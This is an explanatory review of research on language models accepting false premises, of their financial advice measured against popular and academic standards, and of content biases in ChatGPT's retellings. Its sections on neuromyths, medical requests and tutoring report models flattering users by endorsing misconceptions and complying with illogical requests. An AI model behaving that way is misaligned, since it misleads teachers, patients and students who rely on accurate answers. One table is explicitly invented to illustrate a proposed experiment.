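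Suppose a teacher is planning a lesson on the water cycle and asks a chatbot for resources for her visual learners. A reply that accepts the premise might suggest a coloured diagram for the visual learners, a recorded explanation for the auditory ones and a model to build for those who learn through movement. A reply that corrects the premise might explain that pupils do have preferences but don't learn more when teaching matches them. It could then suggest showing the diagram to the whole class, since a cycle is easier to follow in a picture, and having everyone redraw it from memory the next day. Both replies include the diagram, but the first has the teacher prepare three lessons instead of one and keeps the diagram from pupils who might need it.

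Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, compared two ways of presenting 20 neuromyths to free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), DeepSeek and Gemini. They asked whether each myth was correct, then rewrote it as a request that a teacher might make, such as one for resource ideas for "my visual learners". In some prompts, they added a sentence that asked for an answer based on scientific evidence or told the model to correct unsupported assumptions. Two raters each submitted every prompt seven times, always in a new chat.

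| How the researchers asked | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement correct? | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Request that assumes the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Same request, asking for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Same request, asking the model to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

The figures are error rates. An error meant calling a myth correct in response to the direct questions, or failing to point out the misconception in response to the requests. In most earlier surveys, teachers called myths correct 40% to 60% of the time.

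ChatGPT failed on 65% of the requests but misjudged 27% of the direct questions, so ignorance cannot explain most of its failures on the requests. Even if it failed on every request based on a myth it had misjudged, it still went along with a myth it could reject when asked directly in at least 38% of requests. The same calculation gives at least 41% for DeepSeek, which failed on 66% of requests, and at least 25% for Gemini, which failed on 51%.

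*Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, a study led by researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports a similar gap in health advice. Models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests, although they had the information needed to do so. GPT-4 was among those that consistently complied with requests that would produce false medical information.

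The error rates for the requests may exaggerate the harm. A reply that offered good diagrams for the whole class without mentioning learning styles would apparently have counted as an error, because it gave no hint that learning styles are a misconception. The comparison with teachers does not cover the requests, since no teachers responded to them. A colleague asked for ideas for visual learners might also offer some without correcting the misconception.

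Some of the 20 myths are also more debatable than the one about learning styles. All three models consistently accepted that exercises in coordinating perception and movement can improve literacy. Richter and colleagues count this as a myth, but the claim is vague enough that a weak effect would make it true.

### Premises that nobody believes

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and still takes for granted when it is turned into a question or a denial. "Did you stop smoking?" and "You didn't stop smoking" both presuppose that you used to smoke. Answering "yes" or "no" to a question with a false presupposition leaves the falsehood uncorrected, so the only good answer is to reject the question.

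Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested three models on 1,104 German questions, each of which falsely presupposed that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the right-wing AfD had resented its own co-leader giving a language course at a conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers put each question to each model three times and read all the answers with help from other annotators.

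GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84% of its answers and accepted it in 10%, and the rest were unclear. Two much smaller models did far worse. Llama 3 (8B) rejected it in 16% of answers and accepted it in 50%, and Mistral 7B rejected it in 2% and accepted it in 92%. The researchers chose blatant falsehoods that they expected people to reject at once, but they did not test any people. Other experiments have found that people, too, process presupposed information faster and less critically than direct claims.

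The researchers had made these stories up, so the models could not have learnt them as popular beliefs. The small models may have accepted them because they knew too little about German politics to notice anything wrong. That would not explain the results of a similar test in the neuromyth study. Besides the 20 myths, Richter and colleagues used 16 true statements about the brain and wrote requests that assumed the opposite. One request was for mental tasks that suit girls, on the false premise that their brains are larger than boys'.

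The models wrongly rejected the true statements only 6% to 17% of the time. But when a request assumed the opposite of a true statement, they failed to challenge the assumption 58% to 70% of the time, about as often as they failed to challenge the neuromyths. Perhaps half of these reversed claims are also popular errors, such as the idea that creativity depends on the right side of the brain, but a model that accepted only those could not have reached 58%. Models can therefore build advice on a false assumption even when it is not common in human writing.

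GPT-4o rejected 84% of the political premises but only about 35% of the neuromyths hidden in requests. The studies differ in language, subject and wording, so the comparison is rough. The gap may exist because the political questions were about the false event itself, while the teachers' requests were about something else, so the model could fulfil them without checking whether the assumption was true.

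### Belief, deference or a literal reading

A model might go along with a myth for at least three reasons. It may have learnt the myth from its training text and have no better answer. It may defer to the user, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Or it may take the task literally, so that when a user asks for classroom resources based on a myth, it supplies them without correcting the myth. Only the first reason depends directly on how common the myth is in the corpus.

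Moeller and Spitzer, two members of the neuromyth team, favour sycophancy as the explanation for the models' errors. In *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (2025), they say that a chatbot tries to be helpful and matches the assumptions in a prompt. Their best evidence is that errors fell sharply when the prompt told the model to correct unsupported assumptions. But that instruction both signals that the user would welcome disagreement, which should reduce deference, and makes checking the premise part of the task, which should correct an overly literal reading of the prompt. The models therefore had better answers available, but the result does not establish why they had not given them.

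Studies that keep the question the same and change only what the user appears to think give stronger evidence of sycophancy. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic knowledge. Each question came in a message from a student, which sometimes also mentioned one or two possible answers, as in "Is it C?" Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned wrong answers and rose by almost as much when the student suggested the right one. The effect was largest in the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano. The full GPT-4.1 switched 6.2% of the time to an answer the student had mentioned and 1.7% of the time to some other answer.

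Even this comparison leaves some doubt about whether the model is deferring to the user. Students are often right, so a model could reasonably treat a student's suggestion as weak evidence about the answer. Mentioning an option may also make the model more likely to choose it, no matter who mentions it. A good control would attribute the same view to someone other than the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses suitable prompts that describe the same level of expertise either in the first person ("I have just started exploring this topic") or in the third.

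Koopman and Zuccon also varied the user's apparent opinion by putting "I truly believe" or "I'm very sceptical of" before each myth. Models generally accepted more myths when the user claimed to believe them. However, the instructions asked whether "the following statement" was true, and the statement began with "I truly believe", so a model could answer "True" just because the user does believe the myth. Giving the models a web passage made them much less sensitive to the user's opinion.

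More recent models still sometimes endorse misconceptions under pressure. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six school and university subjects. A simulated student stated a misconception and, after the tutor replied, pushed back by citing class notes, asking not to be told they were wrong, or defending the mistake with advanced jargon that did not apply. Both tutors endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their second replies.

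The true figure may be higher. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude, judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 faulted none of its own. The researchers themselves settled the judges' 530 disagreements and found that the tutor had given way in 520 of them. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed, and overturned 10 of those judgments. If the same proportion of the unchecked agreements were wrong, the tutors would have given way in about 23% of cases.

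The researchers did not score the tutors' first replies, so some of these failures may have had nothing to do with pressure. But each misconception appeared with all three kinds of pressure, so knowledge of the subject can't explain why GPT-5.2 gave way 18% of the time when the student asked to be spared correction and only 8% of the time when the student used jargon. It must have been responding to how the student argued. Claude gave way more often to the jargon (18%) than to the plea (9%). Jargon can also make a wrong claim sound more plausible, so Claude's failures may reflect confusion as well as deference.

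None of these studies included a request for help that didn't mention the myth. Such a request is the best test of a learnt belief, because the user has said nothing for the model to agree with. If a chatbot sorts pupils into visual and auditory learners when a teacher has only asked how to explain the water cycle, the idea must have come from its training. A third request could mention the myth but make clear that the teacher doubts it, which would help show whether the model is deferring to the teacher or reading the request literally. The table uses invented results to show what such an experiment might find.

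| The teacher's request | Plans that sort pupils by learning style |
|---|---|
| Asks for ideas for teaching the water cycle | 10% |
| Adds that a school form requires resources for "visual learners", an idea the teacher doubts | 40% |
| Asks instead for resources for "my visual learners" | 60% |

With these figures, a learnt habit would account for the first 10 points. The next 30 would come from carrying out the task as written, since the model would produce those plans even for a teacher who disagreed with learning styles. Deference would account for the last 20, which appear only when the teacher seems to believe in them. The same design would work for health, for example by asking for a beach-day plan with and without a wait between lunch and swimming.

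The three causes may interact in practice, because a learnt belief can make a model more likely to defer to the user. Arvin found that a student's suggestion had little effect when the model had initially given an answer a probability near 0% or 100%, and more effect in between. On one question, GPT-4.1 nano gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 64% and the wrong answer, C, 21%. When the student asked whether the answer was C, the probability of C rose to 99%. Myths that are common in training text may be especially likely to start in this middle range, where a user's assumption can change the model's answer.

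## Popular and academic advice on personal finance

Advice about money is harder to judge than advice about learning styles. A teacher who asks for lessons suited to different learning styles is relying on a false belief, which a good answer should correct. Evidence cannot contradict a rule such as "save a tenth of your income", and economists may think it a poor plan in theory but a good one for somebody who would otherwise save nothing. Personal finance is also one of the few subjects in which someone has compared popular advice with expert theory topic by topic.

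In *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors*, the Yale economist James Choi (2022) compared the advice in popular personal finance books with the recommendations of standard economic models. He took the 50 most popular personal finance books on the reader-review site Goodreads in May 2019 and excluded three that had no advice on the topics he was studying. He classified what the other 47 recommended about saving, investing, debt and mortgages, and published the passages behind each classification. He counted books rather than authors, so his counts overstate the number of independent opinions. For example, Dave Ramsey, an American radio host, wrote three of the 47.

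### Steady saving or steady spending

Twenty-one of the books recommend saving the same share of income at every age, usually 10% to 15%. Economic theory instead recommends that people keep their spending steady and let their saving vary, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them in a lean year than in a rich one.

Suppose a woman earns $30,000 a year for ten years and $70,000 a year for the next thirty, then lives for twenty years in retirement. Ignoring interest, taxes and state pensions, she could spend $40,000 every year if she borrowed $10,000 a year for the first ten years and saved $30,000 a year for the next thirty. If she instead saved 10% of her income throughout her career, she would spend $27,000 a year when young, $63,000 in middle age and only $12,000 in retirement.

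The steady-spending plan works only if someone will lend her $100,000 and her pay rises as expected. In economic models that allow for risky incomes, people avoid borrowing and keep a few months' income in reserve. Many popular authors also recommend an emergency fund, but they tell readers to keep saving at a high rate after building one. One of them, David Chilton, objects that people who have saved nothing for years will not turn into "supersavers" when their income rises.

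Popular books and economists sometimes agree. Twenty-four books recommend index funds, which cheaply track a whole market, and only seven recommend funds whose managers try to beat it. Choi suggests this is because the relevant statistics are easy to calculate and widely publicised. Both groups also favour raising the share of savings held in stocks during early adulthood and lowering it later, but for different reasons. The books mostly argue that stocks become safer the longer one holds them. Economists often argue that a young worker's future wages resemble a large, safe bond, so the worker can take more risk with savings. Only eight books mention future wages in this context.

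### The price of clearing the smallest debt first

To pay the least interest, a borrower should make the minimum payment on every debt and put all spare money towards the one with the highest rate. Ten of the books recommend this order, and ten recommend a different one, though three of these books accept either. The usual alternative is the debt snowball, which Ramsey made famous. The borrower clears the smallest debt first, whatever its interest rate, then adds the freed-up money to the payments on the next smallest. Ramsey concedes that the mathematics may favour paying off the highest-rate debt first, but argues that people need quick wins to keep going.

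In this example, a borrower owes $2,000 at 12% a year and $6,000 at 24%, and can pay $400 a month. The minimum payments are $50 on the small debt and $150 on the large one, which leaves $200 to put toward either. The debts accrue interest monthly, at 1% and 2%. The table compares four ways of repaying them.

| Plan | First debt cleared | Both debts cleared | Total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate first, $400 a month | Month 22 | Month 25 | $1,805 |
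| Smallest debt first, $400 a month | Month 9 | Month 26 | $2,170 |
| Smallest debt first, $452 a month | Month 7 | Month 22 | $1,856 |
| Highest rate first for a year, then only minimum payments | Month 37 | Month 52 | $2,495 |

With the same monthly payment, the snowball adds $365 in interest and takes one month longer, but the borrower clears a first debt after nine months instead of 22. The case for the snowball is in the last row, where someone who starts with the cheaper plan and gives up after a year pays $325 more than someone who sticks with the snowball. If they give up after 15 months instead, the two cost about the same.

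Many people prefer to pay their smallest debt first, as the snowball method recommends, even without encouragement. In *Winning the Battle but Losing the War*, Amar, Ariely and colleagues (2011) asked 43 people with debts on several credit cards how much they planned to pay on each. On average, they planned to put 27% of their payments towards the smallest debt, which made up 16% of the total. In a hypothetical case with two cards, 79% of 33 financial professionals said that a typical consumer should put a $100 rebate entirely towards the card with the higher interest rate. Compared with the advice of this small group of experts, the popular books overrepresent the snowball.

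Amar and colleagues also designed a game in which players manage six debts for 25 simulated years. A player who always pays the debt with the highest interest rate first ends up owing $29,428, while one who always pays the smallest debt first owes $47,861. Players consistently favoured the small debts, even though they earned more if they finished with less debt. The game measures what this habit costs when income is fixed. It could not detect a benefit from motivation, because early success did not give players more money for repayments.

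### Rules that people will follow

Choi argues in defence of popular advice that ordinary people can work out what it requires and that it allows for their limited willpower. The case for simplicity is strongest for decisions such as when to refinance a mortgage. The best rule economists have found depends on the cost of refinancing, the borrower's tax rate, how much interest rates fluctuate and how long the borrower will keep the house, among other things. One popular book instead suggests refinancing when rates have fallen by at least one percentage point.

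The debt snowball, which pays off the smallest balance first, is no simpler than paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first, because both methods require the borrower to sort debts by a single number. The snowball is therefore worth its extra interest only if it motivates borrowers more.

Some laboratory evidence suggests it might be. Brown and Lahey (2014), in *Small Victories*, gave 91 people half an hour to retype 150 strings of characters, arranged in five columns. Participants took 11.1 seconds per string when the columns went from shortest to longest, 12.1 seconds when the columns were equal in length, and 12.5 seconds when they went from longest to shortest. Participants were therefore about 13% faster with the shortest column first than with the longest first.

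To see what such a boost might be worth, Brown and Lahey imagined a borrower with two $10,000 loans, one at 10% and the other at a higher rate. The borrower could pay $300 a month, or 13% more if they cleared the 10% loan first. (The paper gives the larger payment as $369, but its results fit $339, which is 13% more.) Clearing the 10% loan first saved time if the other loan's rate was 16% or less, but saved money only if it was 12% or less. The same boost would let the borrower in the table pay $452 a month and finish three months earlier than with the highest-rate plan, but they would pay $51 more in interest. To match that plan's interest, they would have to pay about $462 a month from the start.

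Half an hour of typing is very different from two years of repayments. When Brown and Lahey let another group choose the order, only 16 of 70 people picked shortest-first. Among those 16, people with more self-control seemed to benefit most. If the same is true of debt, the snowball may be least helpful to people with less self-control, who need the most help.

Evidence from real borrowers is encouraging but weak. David Gal and Blakeley McShane studied about 6,000 clients of a debt settlement company, which negotiates with people's creditors. According to an opinion article republished by Northwestern University (2015), they compared people with identical debts who made similar payments. Those who had closed more accounts were more likely to clear the rest of their debt. McShane told Business Standard that this was due to the satisfaction of "crossing off the list". But Brown and Lahey point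 out that the study could not control for who chose the method. People who close accounts early may be more determined or better organised.

A trial that randomly assigned borrowers to one order or the other would address this problem, but nobody seems to have published one. J-PAL's *Can reframing large debt burdens into smaller goals help individuals reduce debt?* describes a related trial with 4,200 clients of a debt management plan, which only about a third of clients complete. Some receive messages that divide their debt into smaller goals, but the order of repayment stays the same. The trial had no results by July 2024. In another field experiment, described in the Center for Advanced Hindsight's *The effect of encouraging messaging on duration and retention*, encouraging messages did not keep people in their plan. This is only slight evidence against the snowball, because receiving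 encouragement is different from clearing a debt.

Popular advice can change behaviour. Choi cites research by Felix Chopra which found that exposure to Ramsey's radio show reduced households' retail spending by at least 5.4%. This supports the claim that people act on simple, forceful advice about saving, but it does not show that Ramsey's order of repayment helps, because the show promotes many other things.

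### Knowledge that nobody can explain

A more ambitious defence is that a long-lived custom may contain knowledge its followers cannot explain, as with traditional ways of removing poison from food plants. Choi mentions a financial example. Popular advisers used to tell cautious investors to hold more bonds relative to stocks. In 1997 three economists pointed out that this conflicted with a standard theory in which everyone should hold the same mix of risky assets, and cautious people should hold less of that mix and more cash. Within a few years, other economists had shown that the advice could make sense, because long-term bonds protect long-term investors against falling interest rates.

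This case is a good reason not to dismiss advice just because it conflicts with a model, but one success does not show how often popular advice contains such wisdom. Choi goes further when discussing "pay yourself first", the rule that savings should leave your account before you can spend them. The rule dates from 1926 and appears in 16 of the books, and he suggests that its persistence is a sign that it works. Its age is poor evidence for that, because ineffective practices such as bloodletting have lasted far longer. The rule may well be effective anyway, especially when the transfer is automatic.

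Neither defence applies to a simple rule with the wrong number in it. Seven of the books advise retired people to spend 4% of their savings a year. Two of Ramsey's advise 8%, which is no easier to follow and assumes that investments will return 12% a year and inflation will be 4%. If investments instead return 5% a year after inflation, someone who withdraws 8% in the first year and then raises the amount with inflation will run out of money after about 20 years.

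The case for the snowball is strongest when the debts have similar interest rates and the borrower has given up on earlier plans. It is much weaker when the rates are far apart, and also when payments are automatic, because the borrower then needs little motivation to continue.

### What language models recommend

Most studies of models' financial advice have used invented clients. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, instead asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts about their own finances, spending and investments. They kept the prompts of 952 people and used them to simulate 1,000 lives. For each year of a simulated life, they chose a prompt by someone of similar age, income and employment, updated its figures and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. They judged the advice against a life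 cycle model, which calculates how a person should spread spending and risk over a lifetime.

Following GPT-5.2's advice would bring most people closer to the broad principles of the theory. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, whereas almost everyone in the simulation owned some, mostly through diversified funds. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. But popular books also recommend stocks and emergency savings, so these results do not show that GPT-5.2's advice is closer to textbooks than to popular advice. The topics on which Choi found that popular and academic advice disagree are more informative.

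| Topic | Popular books | Economists' benchmark | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving while working | A steady 10–15% of income | Little or nothing when young, much more in midlife | Spend less than income throughout; often a round percentage |
| Spending in retirement | Most often 4% of savings a year | Buy an income for life, or run savings down | 4% or less in 98% of cases |
| Share of savings in stocks | Rises, then falls with age | Rises, then falls with age | Rises, then falls from about 45 |
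| Type of stock fund | Index funds | Index funds | Mostly diversified funds |
| Which debt to repay first | Smallest or highest-rate | Highest-rate | Not tested |

GPT-5.2's advice on saving and on spending in retirement, where the two standards differ, was closer to that of the popular books. To explain how much it told people to save, the researchers had to assume that people value spending next year about 3% more than spending now, whereas economists normally assume they value it less. In the simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. The procedure caused some of this rounding, since the share fell to 19% when GPT-5.2 received each person's full financial details and gave the amounts itself. The share of withdrawals at or below 4% also fell, from 98% to 92%. Limiting replies to 200 words may also have encouraged rules of thumb.

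Some of the advice matched neither academic nor popular recommendations. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2's advice had them cut their spending by a similar proportion, even though they had savings. Economists would have them draw on those savings, and popular authors recommend emergency funds for this situation.

Choukhmane and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a prompt with the person's full circumstances, assumptions about investment returns and taxes, and an instruction to act as an adviser trained in life cycle planning. The advice then relied less on round numbers and protected spending better after a job loss. GPT-5.2 could therefore get closer to the textbook answer than it did for ordinary users, though the prompt also supplied part of the theory. Even then, it seldom recommended rebalancing existing investments. In response to the ordinary prompts,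 Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Terra gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's.

GPT-5.2 tailored its advice to what people wrote. It recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower when a prompt mentioned financial hardship, and about 4 points higher when a prompt mentioned worries about inflation or recession. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Rumpf and others, which found that models responded far more strongly than human advisers to people's stated attitudes to risk.

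Some of the differences between people are harder to justify. To separate the effect of a user's gender from that of their writing, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. For the same prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended putting about half a percentage point less in diversified stock funds when the added sentence was "I am a woman". The recommended share was about another point lower for prompts written by women than for those written by men, whichever sentence was added. These effects are small compared with the random variation in the model's answers. When the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. But random differences tend to cancel out over many users, so a consistent gap still lowers the average share recommended to women.

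The study did not cover advice on managing debt, and there seem to be no published counts of how often models recommend the snowball. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether chatbots lose sight of a user's goal, includes one example in which a user owed $12,000 on a credit card at 24% and wanted to invest in cryptocurrency. An answer that scored full marks for serving the user's goal pointed out that the debt cost $2,880 a year and recommended paying off the highest-rate debt first. The score reflects what the test's designers considered good advice and does not show what models usually recommend.

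### Testing models against both standards

No study seems to have scored models' advice against both popular books and economic theory. Such a study could start with the topics on which Choi found disagreement and ask ordinary people to write questions that don't name any method. Judges who did not know which model wrote each answer would then classify it as the popular rule, the textbook answer, a mixture or neither. Researchers would need to ask each question many times because the answers vary so much.

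Debt advice would be a good test of whether models tailor their recommendations, because researchers could change one fact at a time. Suppose a borrower owes $2,000 at 12% and $6,000 at 13%, and has abandoned two repayment plans. Either order of repayment is defensible, since the snowball method of paying the smallest balance first adds little interest and might help the borrower stick to the plan. If the larger debt's rate rises to 24% and the payments are automatic, paying the highest-rate debt first is clearly better. A model that recommends the snowball in both cases is probably repeating a popular rule, while one that always recommends the highest rate first is ignoring the borrower's history. To find out whether the model recommends the snowball more often than its training text does, researchers would also have to count how often advice to use each order appears in that text.

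## ChatGPT retelling five stories

A model's summary is easier to check for bias than its advice, because researchers can compare it with the original text. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reports the first test of human content biases in a language model. The researchers had ChatGPT summarise the material from five experiments in which people had favoured certain kinds of content.

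The researchers used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. For four of the five sets of material, they asked it to summarise a story, "making sure to make it shorter, if necessary you can omit some information". They then submitted the summary with the same request, and repeated this once, so each chain had three steps. They ran five chains for each story. The same model did every step, whereas in the human experiments a different person did each one.

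To score the summaries, Acerbi and Stubbersfield split each original story into short statements and recorded which ones the summary kept in substance. An independent coder who did not know their predictions repeated most of this coding and largely agreed with theirs. The main statistic, β, is the average share of one kind of content that the summaries kept minus the average share of another kind. If summaries kept three of eight negative events and two of eight positive ones, the shares would be 37.5% and 25%, and β would be 0.125.

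| Material | Example of favoured content | Example of other content | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | The wife prepares the meal | She goes out for drinks with friends | 0.058 |
| A young woman's flight abroad | The man next to her has a nasty cold | The airline moves her to business class | 0.117 |
| Ambiguous details in the same story | A man who takes an old woman's bag is stealing it | He is helping her | 0.183 |
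| A student's life | She has an affair with her professor | She oversleeps and misses a lecture | 0.321 |
| Reports on three products | A running shoe can cause sprained ankles | Its maker analyses how you run | 0.523 |
| Two creation stories | Hairs from a man's chin become spiders | Moral lessons, among other things | 0.076 |

All six results match the human ones, and chance is unlikely to explain any of them (p < 0.01 for the first and p < 0.001 for the rest). But some of the gaps are small. The dinner-party story has 19 statements that fit gender stereotypes and 16 that go against them, so a β of 0.058 amounts to about one statement. The flight story has eight negative events and eight positive ones, and its gap is also about one event.

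Differences in how much each detail matters to the plot could account for gaps of this size. The husband's promotion depends on the dinner party, so any decent summary has to mention it, and it counts as stereotype-consistent. In the flight story, three of the eight negative events belong to one episode, in which a man with a cold sits next to the heroine, the flight attendant refuses to move her, and she is sure she will catch it. One sentence about this episode could preserve all three events, and one about the move to business class could preserve two positive events, so the result depends heavily on which episodes the summaries keep. Some of the details classed as ambiguous were also not very ambiguous. Most readers who learn that a passenger "was surprised by the condition of the toilet" will assume that it was dirty.

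The preference for social information is much larger, at about 9 of 28 statements, but ChatGPT's task differed from the one given to people. Alex Mesoudi and colleagues had passed each of four short passages along a separate chain of people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined the passages into one story about a student called Nancy, so ChatGPT had to choose among them. The passage on Colorado's weather and forest fires does not mention Nancy. The one about her affair and pregnancy comes last and is by far the most dramatic.

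The creation stories came from *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021). For these stories, Acerbi and Stubbersfield compared three kinds of content that people had favoured (social, negative and biologically impossible) with all the other kinds combined. The other kinds included survival information, so this result does not add to the evidence of a preference for dangers.

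### What to tell a friend about running shoes

Only the product reports resemble advice. In one, the prompt described a new running shoe called Lancer, mentioned a friend who wanted to buy it, and asked which items were most important to tell him "so that he makes a good decision". It did not ask for a summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had ChatGPT select seven of eight statements, then six of those seven, and so on until three were left.

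Two of the statements warned of injury, from a strap that could cause sprained ankles in activities other than running and a smooth sole that could make runners slip on certain surfaces. Two described minor drawbacks, that the fabric might smell if not cleaned properly and that the shoe came only in white. The researchers classed the other four as neutral, though some were favourable, such as the claim that the shoes last up to a year longer than other brands. The other two reports, on a hair dye and an acne cream, had the same structure. Each report had five chains, making 15 in all.

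The published gaps imply that ChatGPT never dropped a warning. Averaged over the five rounds, five of the eight statements remained. If u is the average share of neutral statements that survived, the share was u + 0.523 for warnings and u + 0.070 for minor drawbacks. Therefore

2(u + 0.523) + 2(u + 0.070) + 4u = 5,

which gives u = 0.477 and a survival rate of 100% for the warnings. If ChatGPT had chosen at random, both warnings would have been among the last three statements in only about 11% of chains. Warnings made up a quarter of the original list and two-thirds of the final one.

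This preference is strong, but it may lead to good advice. A friend would rather hear that a hair dye can cause severe allergic reactions than that it includes grapeseed oil. The ankle warning is less clearly useful, but ChatGPT always kept it, even though it does not apply to someone who will only run in the shoes.

How much weight a warning deserves depends on how likely the harm is, which the reports didn't include. Suppose a fall costs the average injured runner $400 in treatment and lost pay, and an extra year of wear is worth $60. If the sole injures one buyer in 2,000, the risk costs each buyer 20 cents on average, so the friend should hear about the extra year first. If it injures one in five, the risk costs $80 on average, so the friend should hear the warning first. An adviser who weighs the risk would therefore give different answers in the two cases.

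People seem to give too little weight to how likely a threat is when they decide what to pass on. In transmission chains run by Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer, whose work was the source of the product task, people preferred to pass on threats even when the material presented them as very unlikely, and general negativity did not explain the preference (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, 2017). Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not vary the likelihood of the threats, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether ChatGPT shared this fault or just gave sensible warnings. Adding injury rates to the shoe report would be an easy way to find out.

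Acerbi and Stubbersfield emphasise that a content bias need not be bad, and that a preference for threats can be useful. Acerbi told Dolan (2023), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias*, that a model advising climbers, for example, should give prominence to a storm forecast, but a model summarising the news should not exaggerate dangers. In *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, their written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Stubbersfield and Acerbi (2023) warned that such biases could make people overestimate threats and help misinformation spread, but did not mention that it can be right to keep a warning.

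### How ChatGPT differed from people

ChatGPT kept much more of the gossip about Nancy's affair than of the passage where she asks for directions to a swimming pool. People in the original study, by contrast, remembered gossip and other social information equally well. Gossip explains most of ChatGPT's preference for social information, so the second-largest result in the table comes mainly from one five-sentence passage.

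ChatGPT differed from people on the dinner-party story too. It favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas people at the start of the human chains had remembered details that went against stereotypes better, and the stereotypical ones gained the advantage only later. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reports that later research found a bias towards stereotypical details only when people were communicating with someone else, not when they were simply recalling a story. Surprising details are easy to remember, but people who want others to understand them tend to fall back on shared expectations. ChatGPT has the whole story in front of it and doesn't need to remember anything, so the lack of an early advantage for unexpected details is unsurprising.

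Most of the changes to ChatGPT's stories happened in the first summary, and the next two mainly repeated it. Anyone who asks for a single summary may therefore get the full effect. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with 116 short stories. ChatGPT shortened them sharply in the first retelling and changed little after that. When people retold stories in chains, 55% to 60% of the concepts were new at every step.

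Breithaupt and colleagues also had readers rate how happy or sad each version was. The ratings hardly changed over three retellings, whether by people or ChatGPT. Each of the 116 stories was meant to be either happy or sad, while the flight story mixes good and bad events, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a strong preference for negative details should have made at least the mildly happy stories sadder. The preference may be weak, or may appear only when a retelling lacks room for both the good and bad events.

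### When people favour warnings

Human content biases also depend on the task. Acerbi showed this in 2022 using the same stories to compare retelling with online sharing. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. In one pair, a hospital disease outbreak came either from contaminated faeces in the toilets or from people touching one another. In the retelling experiment, 1,080 people passed the stories along chains of three. Another 1,200 people only said whether they would share a story, either anonymously on a large network or with friends.

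| Content | Retelling from memory | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Favoured | Favoured | Favoured |
| Threatening | Favoured | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Disgusting | No clear effect | Disfavoured | No clear effect |

The odds that people would share the negative story were nearly twice those for its neutral version. Threats had an advantage only in retelling, and only in the main analysis, which counted how much of the whole story survived. When Acerbi counted only the details that differed between versions, the advantage for threats disappeared and one for disgust appeared. Only one story represented each kind of content, and the negative version differed more strongly from its neutral counterpart than the others did, which may have helped it.

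Blaine and Boyer's participants were choosing information for a friend about to choose a shoe, which gives warnings an obvious purpose, while Acerbi's were deciding whether a story was worth posting. The audience also matters. In a study Stubbersfield describes, people preferred to share positive stories with strangers and chose negative ones only for friends. Since people write most public web pages for strangers, a preference for warnings among friends may be much weaker in the text that models learn from.

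### What the summaries reveal about training data

Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that the content ChatGPT favours is probably widespread in its training data. They argue that a model has no evolved instincts, so its biases can come only from its training material, which human preferences have already shaped. Their preprint made the stronger suggestion that such content is overrepresented in the training data. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* accepts a similar inference, that the biases psychologists observe in the laboratory are also present in wider human culture.

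The inference depends on confusing how common a kind of content is with how often writers keep it when they shorten a text. Suppose threats make up 5% of the details in a collection of articles, and the people who summarise the articles keep 40% of the threats but only 20% of everything else. A model that imitated these people perfectly would keep threats at twice the rate of other details, even though threats would make up less than 10% of the details in both the articles and the summaries. A model could also train on a corpus full of threats without learning to prefer them, if the people who wrote the summaries in it kept every kind of detail equally often.

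A more modest conclusion is that ChatGPT learnt from people which details to keep. This would still be an inherited human bias, and it would matter for advice. But nobody examined the training text, so even this is only one possible explanation.

Post-training is one possible source of the biases in ChatGPT's retellings. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers by January 2023, although Acerbi and Stubbersfield mention such training only in connection with the later GPT-4. Raters may have preferred summaries that included the most dramatic event, or advice that mentioned a risk of injury. Biases learnt this way would come from a small group of people OpenAI had chosen, rather than from the culture that produced the corpus. Researchers could test this by giving the same stories to a model before and after post-training.

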